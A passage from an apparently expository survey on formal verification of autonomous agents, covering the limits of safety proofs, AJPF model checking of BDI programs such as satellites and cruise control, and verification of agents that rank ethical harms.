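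Several papers from 2026 examine the drawbacks of such restrictions. As its title indicates, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) concerns safe programs that a given set of approval rules would wrongly reject. A developer can tolerate these rejections if the program can be rewritten in a simpler form.

Self-modification is a harder problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. The paper concludes that a certificate can stay valid automatically only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving. A BDI agent with fixed plans meets this condition, but one that learns new plans would need a new proof after each change. Fisher and colleagues left planning and learning for later work.

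One way around this is to check individual actions instead of the whole agent. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a separate program that inspects each proposed action and allows it only if it conforms to the rules. The developers could verify the governor once, and the result would hold however much the agent learned, as long as the agent could not tamper with the governor. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also argues for verifying individual cases, because every fixed verifier has limits. But a governor has to identify harmful actions, and whether an action is harmful depends on its effects in the world.

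### Proofs about the physical world

Fisher and colleagues avoid modelling the world, but other researchers want proofs about real outcomes. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely enough for mathematical proof. They want hardware that will not run a program without a proof that the program meets the rules, drones that cannot fly without a proof of safety, and biochemical design systems that produce only designs "provably safe for humans".

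They argue that safety against a hostile superintelligence requires proof, because if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. Their reasoning is sound for a finite, completely described machine. But if the description of a physical system is incomplete, the lack of a proof shows only that the description allows a violation, which may be impossible in reality.

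Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more careful approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result can be a bound on the probability of harm. They also show that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000.

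Dickson (2024) attacked both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on the online forum LessWrong. Dickson's main argument is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof of good behaviour for any machine in the physical world. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk.

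Dickson's harder example is a machine that synthesises DNA. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

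The defenders replied that Dickson had demanded too much. Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment that Dalrymple and colleagues don't promise a failure rate of zero, since their specifications can include probabilities. Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that a model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus enter. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

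Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal but was not persuaded. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biology alone would take something like a thousand years of progress, partly because scientists don't know what much human RNA does. In reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that its advocates restrict it to well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general when arguing that it matters.

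Ammann concedes much of what is disputed. Ammann considers the method unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and for problems that depend on what particular people do, but expects it to work for electrical grids, supply chains and secure software. Omohundro's account of DNA synthesis is even narrower. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine can make nothing else. That seems achievable and needs no model of the human body, but it is much less than the designs provably safe for humans that were promised in the 2023 paper, so Dickson's reading of that paper was reasonable. The approved list has the same role as the definition of `bad` in a BDI agent. The board has to get the biology right, because the proof covers only whether the machine keeps to the list.

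Dickson has the stronger argument on the central point, which is that a proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013) starts by conceding this, so Dickson's criticisms do little to weaken its thesis. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but describes them as still "challenging to construct".

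Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. An explicit assumption can still be false, but engineers can test it and write a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports when an assumption fails. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but these guarantees depend on their assumptions, so someone has to notice when an assumption stops holding.

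### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing verified software into four steps: finding a suitable algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. They wanted humans to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

By late 2026, AI systems were producing many machine-checked proofs, including some of new mathematical results. Dickson had expected AI to help with proving but thought modelling and specification were harder. The progress so far fits that view. Mathematics is a favourable case because the statement to be proved is usually exact before work starts, whereas a requirement like "don't harm anyone in the building" is not exact.

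Making proofs easier to produce changes less for BDI agents than one might expect, because the model checker already does the proving automatically. AI provers might help with programs that have too many states for the model checker to search. The designers would still have to decide which percepts the agent can receive, which beliefs should follow from them and which situations count as bad. Ammann suggests that AI could help with these decisions by generating surprising consequences of a draft specification, to help people notice gaps. For the nuclear store, such a tool might produce a run in which the rover obeys every rule but blocks the emergency exit. The designers could then add that case to their definition of `bad` and run the model checker again.

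## Exhaustive checking of agent programs

Running the model checker again can take seconds or hours. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) reports that AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, took ten seconds to prove one requirement on a satellite's decision-maker and well over an hour for another. Much of the difference comes from the number of percepts the satellite could receive, because AJPF tries every combination of them.

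### Running the program down every branch

A Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter normally runs on a standard Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. For model checking, researchers replace the standard machine with Java PathFinder, a modified virtual machine that can save the complete state of a running program and return to it later. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a version that can also read the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action.

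The agent also needs percepts, which come from a verification environment, a small Java program that stands in for the sensors and the outside world. In its simplest form, this program picks percepts at random. An ordinary run would follow only one outcome of each random choice, but AJPF saves the state at the choice, follows one outcome, then returns to the saved state and follows the next.

A cruise-control agent shows how the search goes. It has the goal of driving at the speed limit and can receive four percepts: `safe` (it is safe to accelerate), `at_speed_limit`, `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates`. The requirement is that the car accelerates only when it believes this is safe:

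□(A accelerate → B safe)

1. The researchers list the percepts the agent can receive. They find them in the code that turns sensor readings into facts.
2. AJPF translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that follows a run and tracks whether the run can still break the requirement.
3. The agent starts, and the verification environment chooses one of the 16 combinations of percepts. AJPF saves the state so that it can return for the other 15.
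4. The agent goes through its reasoning cycle. On the branch where only `safe` arrives, it accelerates. AJPF finds `safe` in the belief store, so the requirement holds so far.
5. The agent has now acted, so the environment chooses again, and the search splits into 16 more branches.
6. When AJPF arrives at a state it has already explored, it goes back to the last untried branch. The proof is complete when no untried branches remain.
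7. If a run breaks the requirement, AJPF stops and returns that run as a counterexample.

To check requirements with "eventually", the checker looks for loops, since no single moment can show that something will never happen. If a run returns to an earlier state and the awaited event has not happened on the way, the agent could repeat that loop forever.

Most model checkers explore a separate model of a program, which somebody has to write or generate. Early work on BDI agents did this by translating a restricted version of AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. A proof about the translated program applies to the original only if the translation is accurate. AJPF avoids this problem for the agent's own code by checking it directly, which helps with certification, where the authorities may want evidence about the program that will run in flight.

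This makes verification much slower. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which SPIN verified a property in 65 seconds and AJPF took 9 hours on the same property, about 500 times as long.

AJPF runs the agent's real code, but only in a model of its environment. Dennis and colleagues simplify this model by treating reasoning as instantaneous, so percepts change only when the agent acts. If a percept changes while the agent is reasoning on a real satellite, the proof doesn't cover that run.

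### Two robots in a collapsed building

The search-and-rescue robot from the previous section has a partner that lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues put the searching robot on a three-by-three grid with one buried person. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

To get from there to an actual discovery, they added three assumptions:

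- The searcher believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The searcher is always in the square it believes it is in.
- The person does not move.

A separate theorem prover then showed automatically that the searcher finds the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because someone could crawl into a square the robot has already checked.

AJPF checked each robot in the pair alone, supplying both percepts and messages at random. It proved that a searcher that believes it has found someone eventually sends the location to the lifter, and that a lifter that receives such a message eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, these results together imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free.

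Checking the robots separately saves a lot of work. Two programs with 1,000 states each can have up to a million combined states, but two separate checks examine only 2,000 in total.

The result about the lifter is weaker than it sounds, because that version concludes that the person is free once it has moved some rubble. A more careful version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. The researchers could not prove the same requirement for this version, because the sensors may never report this. They could prove only that it eventually intends to free the person, or already believes that it has. To prove the stronger conclusion, they had to assume that a lifter with this intention will eventually believe the rubble is clear.

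So the worse program was easier to verify. When a requirement mentions only what an agent believes, a program can satisfy it by having the agent form beliefs on too little evidence, and AJPF cannot detect this.

### The satellite that headed for two places

The rescue robots were small programs written to illustrate the method. The satellite's program came from a project on satellite control, and its developers had not planned to verify it. They had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course by hand.

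Each satellite must take a position in a formation, such as the middle of a line. It has thrusters on three axes (x, y and z), each with two fuel lines, so it can switch lines if one ruptures. A layer of code between the sensors and the agent monitors the fuel pressure and reports only that a thruster is broken. The researchers went through this code and listed each fact it could add or remove as a percept.

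The agent does not calculate its own route or fire its own thrusters, so nobody could prove from its program alone that the satellite reaches its position. The proofs say what the agent will come to believe if other components do their jobs:

| What AJPF proved | Percepts that could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning a route and flying it both succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
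| If planning, flying and switching fuel lines all succeed, and no broken thruster forces it to abort, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

In the second row, only the x thruster could fail. The researchers wanted to let the other two fail as well, but the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. They had written the assumptions into the requirement itself, in the form "if these assumptions hold, then the satellite gets there", so AJPF had to track every assumption along every run. Writing assumptions this way keeps them visible, but it can slow the check.

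The number of states is an unreliable guide to how long a check takes, because new states take longer to generate when the program does a lot of logical inference. Checking that a separate leader agent, which tells the satellites which positions to take, could move them from a square into a line took 1 hour and 5 minutes for only 3,333 states. In these experiments, AJPF explored roughly one to seven states a second on a dual-core laptop.

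One requirement was that the leader never believe it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula requires that if satellite 1 is on the left, it is not in both the middle and the right. A satellite assigned to the left and the middle would satisfy that, so the formula needs "or" where it has "and". This may be only a misprint, but a model checker would still prove the weaker formula, and a reader who saw only the English sentence would think the program safer than the proof shows.

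The failed proofs were probably more valuable than the successful ones. Fisher and colleagues describe a satellite that can be knocked off its path by gas venting from a broken fuel line. It then has to deal with the thruster and calculate a new route. If a message telling it to go somewhere else arrives during this process, its goals and plans can interact so that it tries to fly to two places at once. The researchers found this bug when they failed to prove that the satellite would always get back on its path.

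AJPF also exposed gaps in how the program handled rapid changes. A thruster might break after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or fail again just after a successful repair. The researchers added plans for these cases. According to Dennis and colleagues, simulation and testing had not revealed these errors. A tester would have had to think of sending a new order in the middle of a repair. The model checker covers that case because it tries every event on its list.

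The researchers worked out the possible messages by reading the other agents' code, so the list left out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. They say that the proofs do not cover malicious agents that send conflicting orders.

### Why the cases multiply

Each yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations, so *n* percepts give 2ⁿ. If the agent receives a fresh combination at each of *k* steps, the number of possible sequences is

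(2ⁿ)ᵏ = 2ⁿᵏ

| Percepts | Combinations at each step | Sequences over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 | 256 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

Many sequences lead to the same state, so AJPF does not have to follow each one separately. If it did, state explosion would make the method hopeless. An agent that has braked twice may have the same beliefs, goals and intentions as one that has braked ten times, and then AJPF needs to explore what happens next only once. This lets it prove properties of runs of unlimited length.

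Merging states avoids most of the extra computation that long runs require, but not the extra computation that more percepts require. With *b* yes-or-no beliefs there can be 2ᵇ different belief stores, and each can occur with different goals and half-finished intentions. Adding a second agent multiplies the number of possible states again.

Researchers can reduce the number of cases by leaving out combinations that make no sense, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. Dennis and colleagues included that combination in their first check of the cruise control. They note that such cases may not be superfluous, since a faulty sensor could report both. If an omitted case occurs on the road, the proof no longer applies.

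### Cruise control with a well-behaved driver

The first check of the cruise control proved the requirement above, that the car accelerates only if it believes doing so is safe. A version for several lanes keeps left and overtakes on the right, following British rules, and AJPF proved that it changes lane only if it believes the move is safe.

Both proofs were meant to fit with earlier work by Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor, who had modelled the cars' motion mathematically and proved that the cars would not collide if they kept a certain distance, calculated from speed, braking power and reaction time. AJPF showed that the agent's additional goals and driving rules did not make it break the limits in that proof. It did not check that the car calculates `safe` correctly.

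Dennis describes a later study of what happens when researchers restrict the percepts. It used a different requirement:

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

Once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, from any later moment it must eventually believe either that it is safe again or that it is braking. The car must not stay forever in a situation it no longer considers safe without braking. The first "B safe" excludes runs in which the car never believes it is safe, because the program brakes only when it loses that belief.

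The researchers first checked this with unrestricted percepts. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. Read as rules about which percepts can occur together, these assumptions leave 10 of the 16 combinations.

| Verification environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of percepts | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Only combinations that fit the two assumptions | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

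The assumptions cut the number of states by about two-thirds and the time by about three-quarters. The researchers built them into the verification environment instead of adding them to the formula. This removed branches from the search, so the assumptions had the opposite effect from the satellite's.

One of the assumptions is doubtful, because real drivers do accelerate when it isn't safe. The original program could handle this because it overrode a driver who tried. When the researchers removed that protection, the program failed the check that allowed any percepts to arrive. It still passed the check that assumed drivers accelerate only when it is safe, so that assumption had hidden a serious fault.

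The researchers dealt with this by using the same assumptions in verification and at runtime. They wrote the assumptions as a trace expression, a formal description of which events may follow which. One tool turned the expression into the verification environment for AJPF, and another turned it into a runtime monitor. After each permitted event, the monitor computes which events may come next. If the driver accelerates while `safe` holds, the monitor reports nothing. If `safe` disappears and the driver then accelerates, the expression doesn't allow that event, so the monitor reports a violation.

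The altered program ran in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. The monitor detected the broken assumption and gave a warning.

The demonstration used one program, with a fault the researchers had inserted. It shows that the mechanism works, but not how often warnings would come in ordinary driving or whether they would come early enough to help. A warning means that the proof no longer covers what the car is doing, whether or not a crash is close. Dennis leaves open what the car should do next. It could record the event, hand over to a human or enter a fail-safe mode.

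The monitor also misses the same perception errors as the agent if it receives only the agent's percepts. If perception reports `safe` when the car in front is ten metres away, a driver who accelerates satisfies both assumptions, and the monitor raises no alarm. It can detect unexpected driver behaviour, but it would need an independent source of information to detect a plausible sensor error.

### What AJPF leaves out

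Dennis and colleagues call their verification technology very slow and name this as the most urgent problem. The virtual machine has to execute real Java code to produce each new state, one state at a time. One remedy they were exploring is slicing, which removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the requirement. Another is to use AJPF to generate a model and pass it to a faster checker. This means checking a separate model again, but the running program produces it, so nobody has to write it by hand.

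Requirements checked with AJPF cannot include time limits, so for vehicle platoons Dennis and her colleagues wrote a simplified version of the agent for UPPAAL, a model checker with clocks. The simplified version left out many of the details for handling unexpected events, such as receiving a permission to join that nobody had requested. They used AJPF to check the full program without clocks.

The search also ignores probability. AJPF checks only whether a bad run exists, so a sensor fault that occurs once in a million readings counts the same as one that occurs half the time. This is appropriate for program bugs, which should not be there at all, but less helpful for sensors. Every sensor sometimes fails, so a requirement that depends on accurate readings will always have a counterexample.

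Dennis and colleagues would like to prove, for example, that if sensor data are correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. The 97 per cent would depend on the program as well as its sensors. If errors were independent and one wrong reading were enough to cause failure, only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, of runs with ten readings would succeed. A program that achieved 97 per cent over such runs would have to tolerate some errors.

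### Other checkers for BDI programs

Several groups forgo checking the running program directly to gain features that AJPF lacks. Yang and Holvoet's translator for vGOAL, a language for specifying autonomous decisions, uses the language's own interpreter to compute every possible next state. It passes the resulting model to NuSMV, which checks whether properties hold, or to Storm, which also handles probabilities. Yang and Holvoet prove that the model behaves exactly as vGOAL's rules prescribe, which addresses much of the concern about faulty translation.

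Their test case is a warehouse in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. Actions can fail, and the specification can give each action a probability of success. With one delivery per robot, all from the same station, the model had 1,799 states and the whole process took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries per robot, from a mixture of stations, the model had 45,743 states and the process took 7 hours and 21 minutes. About 94 per cent of that time was spent building the model, so a faster checker would have saved little time.

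Yang and Holvoet therefore added a quick search for errors. It checks each robot alone and then all three robots together with one delivery each, in every combination. The largest case needed 11 small checks, which took 25 minutes in total. An error in any of them shows that the full specification is faulty, but finding none does not prove it sound, since the robots might get in each other's way only after one has started its second delivery.

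The benefit of calculating probabilities is still mostly undemonstrated. Yang and Holvoet compared the two checkers using requirements that both could express, such as that the robots stay safe with probability 1. These are yes-or-no questions written as probabilities, and they don't show how likely a mission is to succeed.

*CAN-VERIFY* (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for programmers with no training in logic. It accepts requirements in fixed English phrases and checks programs written in CAN, a BDI language that lets an agent pursue tasks in parallel and recover from failed plans. The tool translates the program into bigraphs, a mathematical notation that represents the agent's current state as a graph and its possible steps as rules for rewriting that graph.

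One of their examples is a drone that analyses volcanic dust and takes photographs at the same time. Both tasks need the drone's memory and its storage, and both are free at the start. The tool found that the mission sometimes fails. The program's action descriptions show how this can happen:

1. The drone adopts the plans for both tasks, because memory and storage are free.
2. The dust task starts collecting and occupies the memory.
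3. The photo task saves its pictures and occupies the storage.
4. The dust task now needs storage to send its results, and the photo task needs memory to compress its pictures. Each holds what the other needs, so neither can finish.

As in the shopping plan, where the money was lost on the way, the conditions were true when the agent adopted the plans but no longer true by the time it tried to carry them out. Doing one task after the other fixes the problem, and the tool confirmed that the changed program always succeeds.

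Xu and colleagues also point out that Gwendolen always takes the first plan that applies, whereas the rules of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan. With fixed priorities, the robot that puts "stop" before "follow the path" is correct, but if the agent may choose either plan, it can break the requirement whenever an obstacle and a path appear together. A proof that covers every choice still holds if the plans are reordered, but requiring one rules out programs that are safe because of their order.

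A third approach verifies the agent partly at design time and partly while the car drives. In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) built a car that looks for a parking space and chooses its actions with a BDI agent. Before the car drives, the model checker MCMAS tests its rules for inconsistency and instability. Rules are inconsistent if they can make the same statement both true and false, and unstable if applying them repeatedly never settles on an answer. MCMAS covered 1,052,670 states in 0.038 seconds.

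MCMAS could do this because it stores whole sets of states as compact decision diagrams and operates on those sets, rather than visiting states one at a time. The comparison with AJPF is still unfair, since MCMAS checked a model made of simple true-or-false rules, while AJPF had to execute a complete agent program.

While the car drives, the agent builds small probabilistic models of nearby people and vehicles and updates them in every 100-millisecond reasoning cycle. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, uses these models to rate the available actions, and the car takes the one most likely to succeed. In one example, a pedestrian has a 0.6 probability of continuing to walk in the same lane, 0.3 of changing lane and 0.1 of stopping. The calculation is exact, but the estimated probabilities come from recorded behaviour and may not fit the person in front of the car. The designers therefore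 added fixed rules that make the car slow when something moving comes within 6 metres in front of it and stop when the distance falls to 3 metres.

All these tools start from facts such as "battery low" and leave the code that produces those facts unchecked. Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, include that code in the check. Their example is a drone that inspects pylons. The model checker nuXmv receives the battery level, altitude and distances as numbers, together with the thresholds that turn them into facts. If the numbers can take infinitely many values, the search covers only runs up to a certain length and may miss errors in longer ones. Rounding the numbers to a limited range of whole numbers can make the search complete, but the model of the world is then coarser.

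One of the drone's requirements is that it is at the landing site whenever its altitude is zero. One of the assumptions is that its altitude drops to zero only when it carries out the action `land`, which rules out a crash. The assumption is reasonable for finding mistakes in the decision rules, and because it is written down, readers can see that the proof does not cover crashes.

The tools differ most in what they let the outside world do:

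| Tool | What it explores | What can happen outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | the running Gwendolen program | any listed percept can come or go whenever the agent acts |
| vGOAL translator with NuSMV or Storm | a model generated by the language's interpreter | actions succeed or fail, with probabilities if required |
| CAN-verify | a bigraph model of the program | actions have the effects the programmer wrote down, from one or more sets of starting beliefs |
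| MCMAS with PRISM | the agent's rules before driving, and its options during driving | people and vehicles move with estimated probabilities |
| nuXmv framework | decision rules and the thresholds behind the percepts | numerical readings vary within stated assumptions |

These studies don't show how the tools rank by speed, because they used different programs on different computers. Yang and Holvoet left a direct comparison with AJPF for future work. For a small decision-maker with a handful of percepts, AJPF's slowness may be tolerable, since losing a satellite is far worse than waiting an hour for a result. For a larger one, the designers have to restrict the percepts or check a simpler model, and then show that the real system stays within those restrictions.

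## Verifying agents that rank harms

An agent that refuses everything it believes to be harmful has no permitted choice when every option carries some risk, as with the aircraft that lost engine power. Researchers can avoid this by giving the agent a ranking of harms and requiring it to take the least bad option. A proof then has to cover how the agent compares options, and its value depends on whether the ranking is right.

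### An aircraft choosing where to land

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen into a language called Ethan, whose agents rank plans by the ethical principles they might break. An Ethan agent normally uses plans based on the Rules of the Air, which the researchers assume to be ethical. It uses this ranking only when none of those plans is available or the ones it has tried have failed. It then gets new options from a separate route planner, which labels each one with the principles it risks breaking.

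The ranking for the aircraft has four principles. Harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. Between two plans, the agent prefers the one whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it compares the number of violations at that level, then at each lower level, until it finds a difference.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an emergency landing with four possible sites:

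| Landing site | What it puts at risk | When the ranking allows it |
|---|---|---|
| empty field | nothing | whenever it is available |
| empty public road | property | if there is no empty field |
| field with overhead power lines | property | if there is no empty field |
| field with people in it | people | if there is nowhere else |

The road and the power lines rank equally, so the agent may choose either. In the original version, which had more detailed rules, landing among the power lines also risked hitting objects on the ground and damaging the aircraft, so the agent preferred the road.

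The researchers used AJPF to explore the aircraft's choices in three ways, which Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, lists. They gave the agent unnamed plans with every combination of violations and checked that it always chose the least unethical. They also fixed the sites and their consequences but varied which sites were available, which gives 16 combinations for four sites. This check showed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. One could write the requirement as

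□(A land_on_road → ¬B available(empty_field))

Finally, Dennis and colleagues kept the plans fixed and varied whether each one succeeded. Another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps coming after the agent has turned right, as the Rules of the Air require. Turning left breaks only that rule. Returning to base risks a mid-air collision. An emergency landing carries the same risk, may also hit something on the ground, and breaks a rule about low flying. The agent tries turning left and, if that fails, returns to base. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each requirement. The four requirements they print compare only the gravest violations, so an agent that made the emergency landing after turning left had failed would also satisfy them. They say that further requirements of the same kind can cover the rest of the ranking.

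Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) describe their result in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* as a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The proof therefore still holds if the agent lands among people because perception reported a crowded field as empty or the planner labelled it wrongly. The prototype had no general planner, and the researchers wrote the options and labels for each scenario by hand.

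The ranking is also crude, because it records whether a plan might break a principle but not how likely or severe the violation is. The earlier example involved a choice between a field, where probably only the aircraft would be damaged, and a road, where a driver might be killed. An agent minimising expected harm would choose the road once the chance of a death fell below one in 10,000, but an agent with a strict ranking would choose the field however small that chance became. The advantage of a strict ranking is that nobody has to justify a figure for how many wrecked aircraft are as bad as one death.

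### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, replaced handwritten labels with predictions. Their robot simulates each option before acting, and a BDI agent acts as a governor, choosing between them. They used Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as the ethical code for testing because the laws are simple and well known, though they acknowledged the laws' shortcomings. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and under the third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

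In the experiments, a second robot played a human who might be walking towards danger. The governor made each decision as follows.

1. The robot's ordinary controller suggests tasks, such as walking to object A, which is dangerous, or to object B, which is safe.
2. A simulator predicts where the robot and the human will go under each task. It assumes that the human is walking straight towards an object and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. For each task it calculates how close the human and the robot would come to danger, and how close the robot would get to its objective.
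3. If the human would come too close to danger under every suggested task, the agent adopts the belief that it needs other options. A planner then adds three points where the robot could step into the human's path.
4. The agent stores each candidate task as a belief, such as `task(t1)`, and compares the tasks in pairs using the simulator's figures. It considers danger to the human first, then any objective a human has ordered, then danger to the robot.
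5. It adds a belief that the winner is the current task, and the rest of the robot carries it out.

The comparison does not distinguish between outcomes that both meet the danger threshold, which was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments. Two tasks that leave the human 2 and 3 metres from danger tie under the first law, but a task that leaves the human 1.4 metres away ranks above one that leaves 1 metre. Setting these thresholds is also an ethical decision. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger could make it more inclined to protect itself.

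The governor was verified without the simulator, and the verification environment supplied the comparisons directly. Under each law, either task can be better or the two can tie, so three laws give 27 combinations for one pair of tasks. Three tasks make three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations, before counting tie-breakers such as walking distance. AJPF checked one requirement for each law. The third, for example, is that if the agent chooses the task that is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative must be worse under the first or second law.

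| Tasks to compare | Rankings allowed | States | Time per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | 1,192 | 43 to 52 s |
| 3 | any | not completed | stopped after a week |
| 3 | only consistent ones | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 h |

An inconsistent ranking is circular, as when task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. The agent then finds no best task and selects nothing. It is safe to assume here that this won't happen, because rankings based on measured distances cannot be circular.

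AJPF checked the agent with three tasks, but in the rescue experiments the agent compared five, two suggested by the controller and three added by the planner. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three. The result probably extends to five, since the agent always compares tasks in pairs, but AJPF did not check this. It also checked a model generated from the robot's Python code, so the researchers accepted AJPF's slowness without the benefit of checking the code that runs.

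They then tested the governor on two NAO humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One robot played the human and walked at about half the speed of the other.

| Situation | What the governed robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own objective is the dangerous object, and the human stands still | went to the safe object |
| The human orders it to the dangerous object and stands still | went to the dangerous object |
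| The human walks towards the dangerous object | intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
| The human gives the order and also walks towards the dangerous object | intercepted the human, then obeyed |

A fifth experiment added a preference for reaching the meeting point early. The robot then met the human on the path instead of approaching from the side as before, even though the meeting took place closer to the danger.

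The experiments show that the ranking produced the intended behaviour on physical robots, even though the simulator's predictions of walking times were inaccurate. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial of each situation and give no success rates. The robot playing the human was programmed to stop whenever the other robot came within half a metre, so the trials don't show that the other robot could protect a person who walked round it.

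A robot that makes the correct choice may still fail to prevent harm. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe earlier experiments in which a small robot tried to keep other robots, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. It always saved a single "human". With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. When Dennis and colleagues modelled a similar scenario on a five-by-five grid, they could not prove that both humans would stay out of the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They could prove that a human stays out if the robot has a safe path to that human whenever it believes the human is in danger.

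### The smart home that would not evacuate

An agent can also apply a theory from moral philosophy instead of a ranked list. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built Juno, an agent system that supports several such theories, and tested it on a smart home that can turn on lights, start a games console and evacuate the residents. A utilitarian version chose the action with the best total of good and bad results. Another version first applied Immanuel Kant's principle, which rejects any action that uses a person merely as a means. This version would start the console to keep the children quiet while a parent wrapped their presents, because the children benefit, but would not start it to keep them quiet while the parent watched television. AJPF proved that both versions attempt an evacuation whenever they believe there is a fire.

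Dennis and Fisher later described a version that would not evacuate. It used the principle of double effect, from Catholic theology, which can permit harm as a side effect of doing good but never as the means. Under a standard reading, the principle permits diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, because that death plays no part in saving the five. It forbids pushing a bystander in front of the trolley to stop it.

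In the smart-home example it is dark and the house is on fire. Turning on the lights lets people see, and if they can see when the home attempts an evacuation, they leave and are safe. The lights being on has a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has a value of +10. The model lists "lights on" as the intended result of turning on the lights, and "people leave the house" as the intended result of the evacuation attempt. If everything without a printed value counts as 0, the option of doing both fares as follows:

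| Condition | Values in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | both actions 0 | met |
| 2. No intended result is bad | lights on −1, leaving 0 | fails |
| 3. At least one intended result is good | lights on −1, leaving 0 | fails |
| 4. No bad result is the means to a good one | lights on (−1) leads to people being safe (+10) | fails |
| 5. The results are good overall | −1 + 10 = 9 | met |

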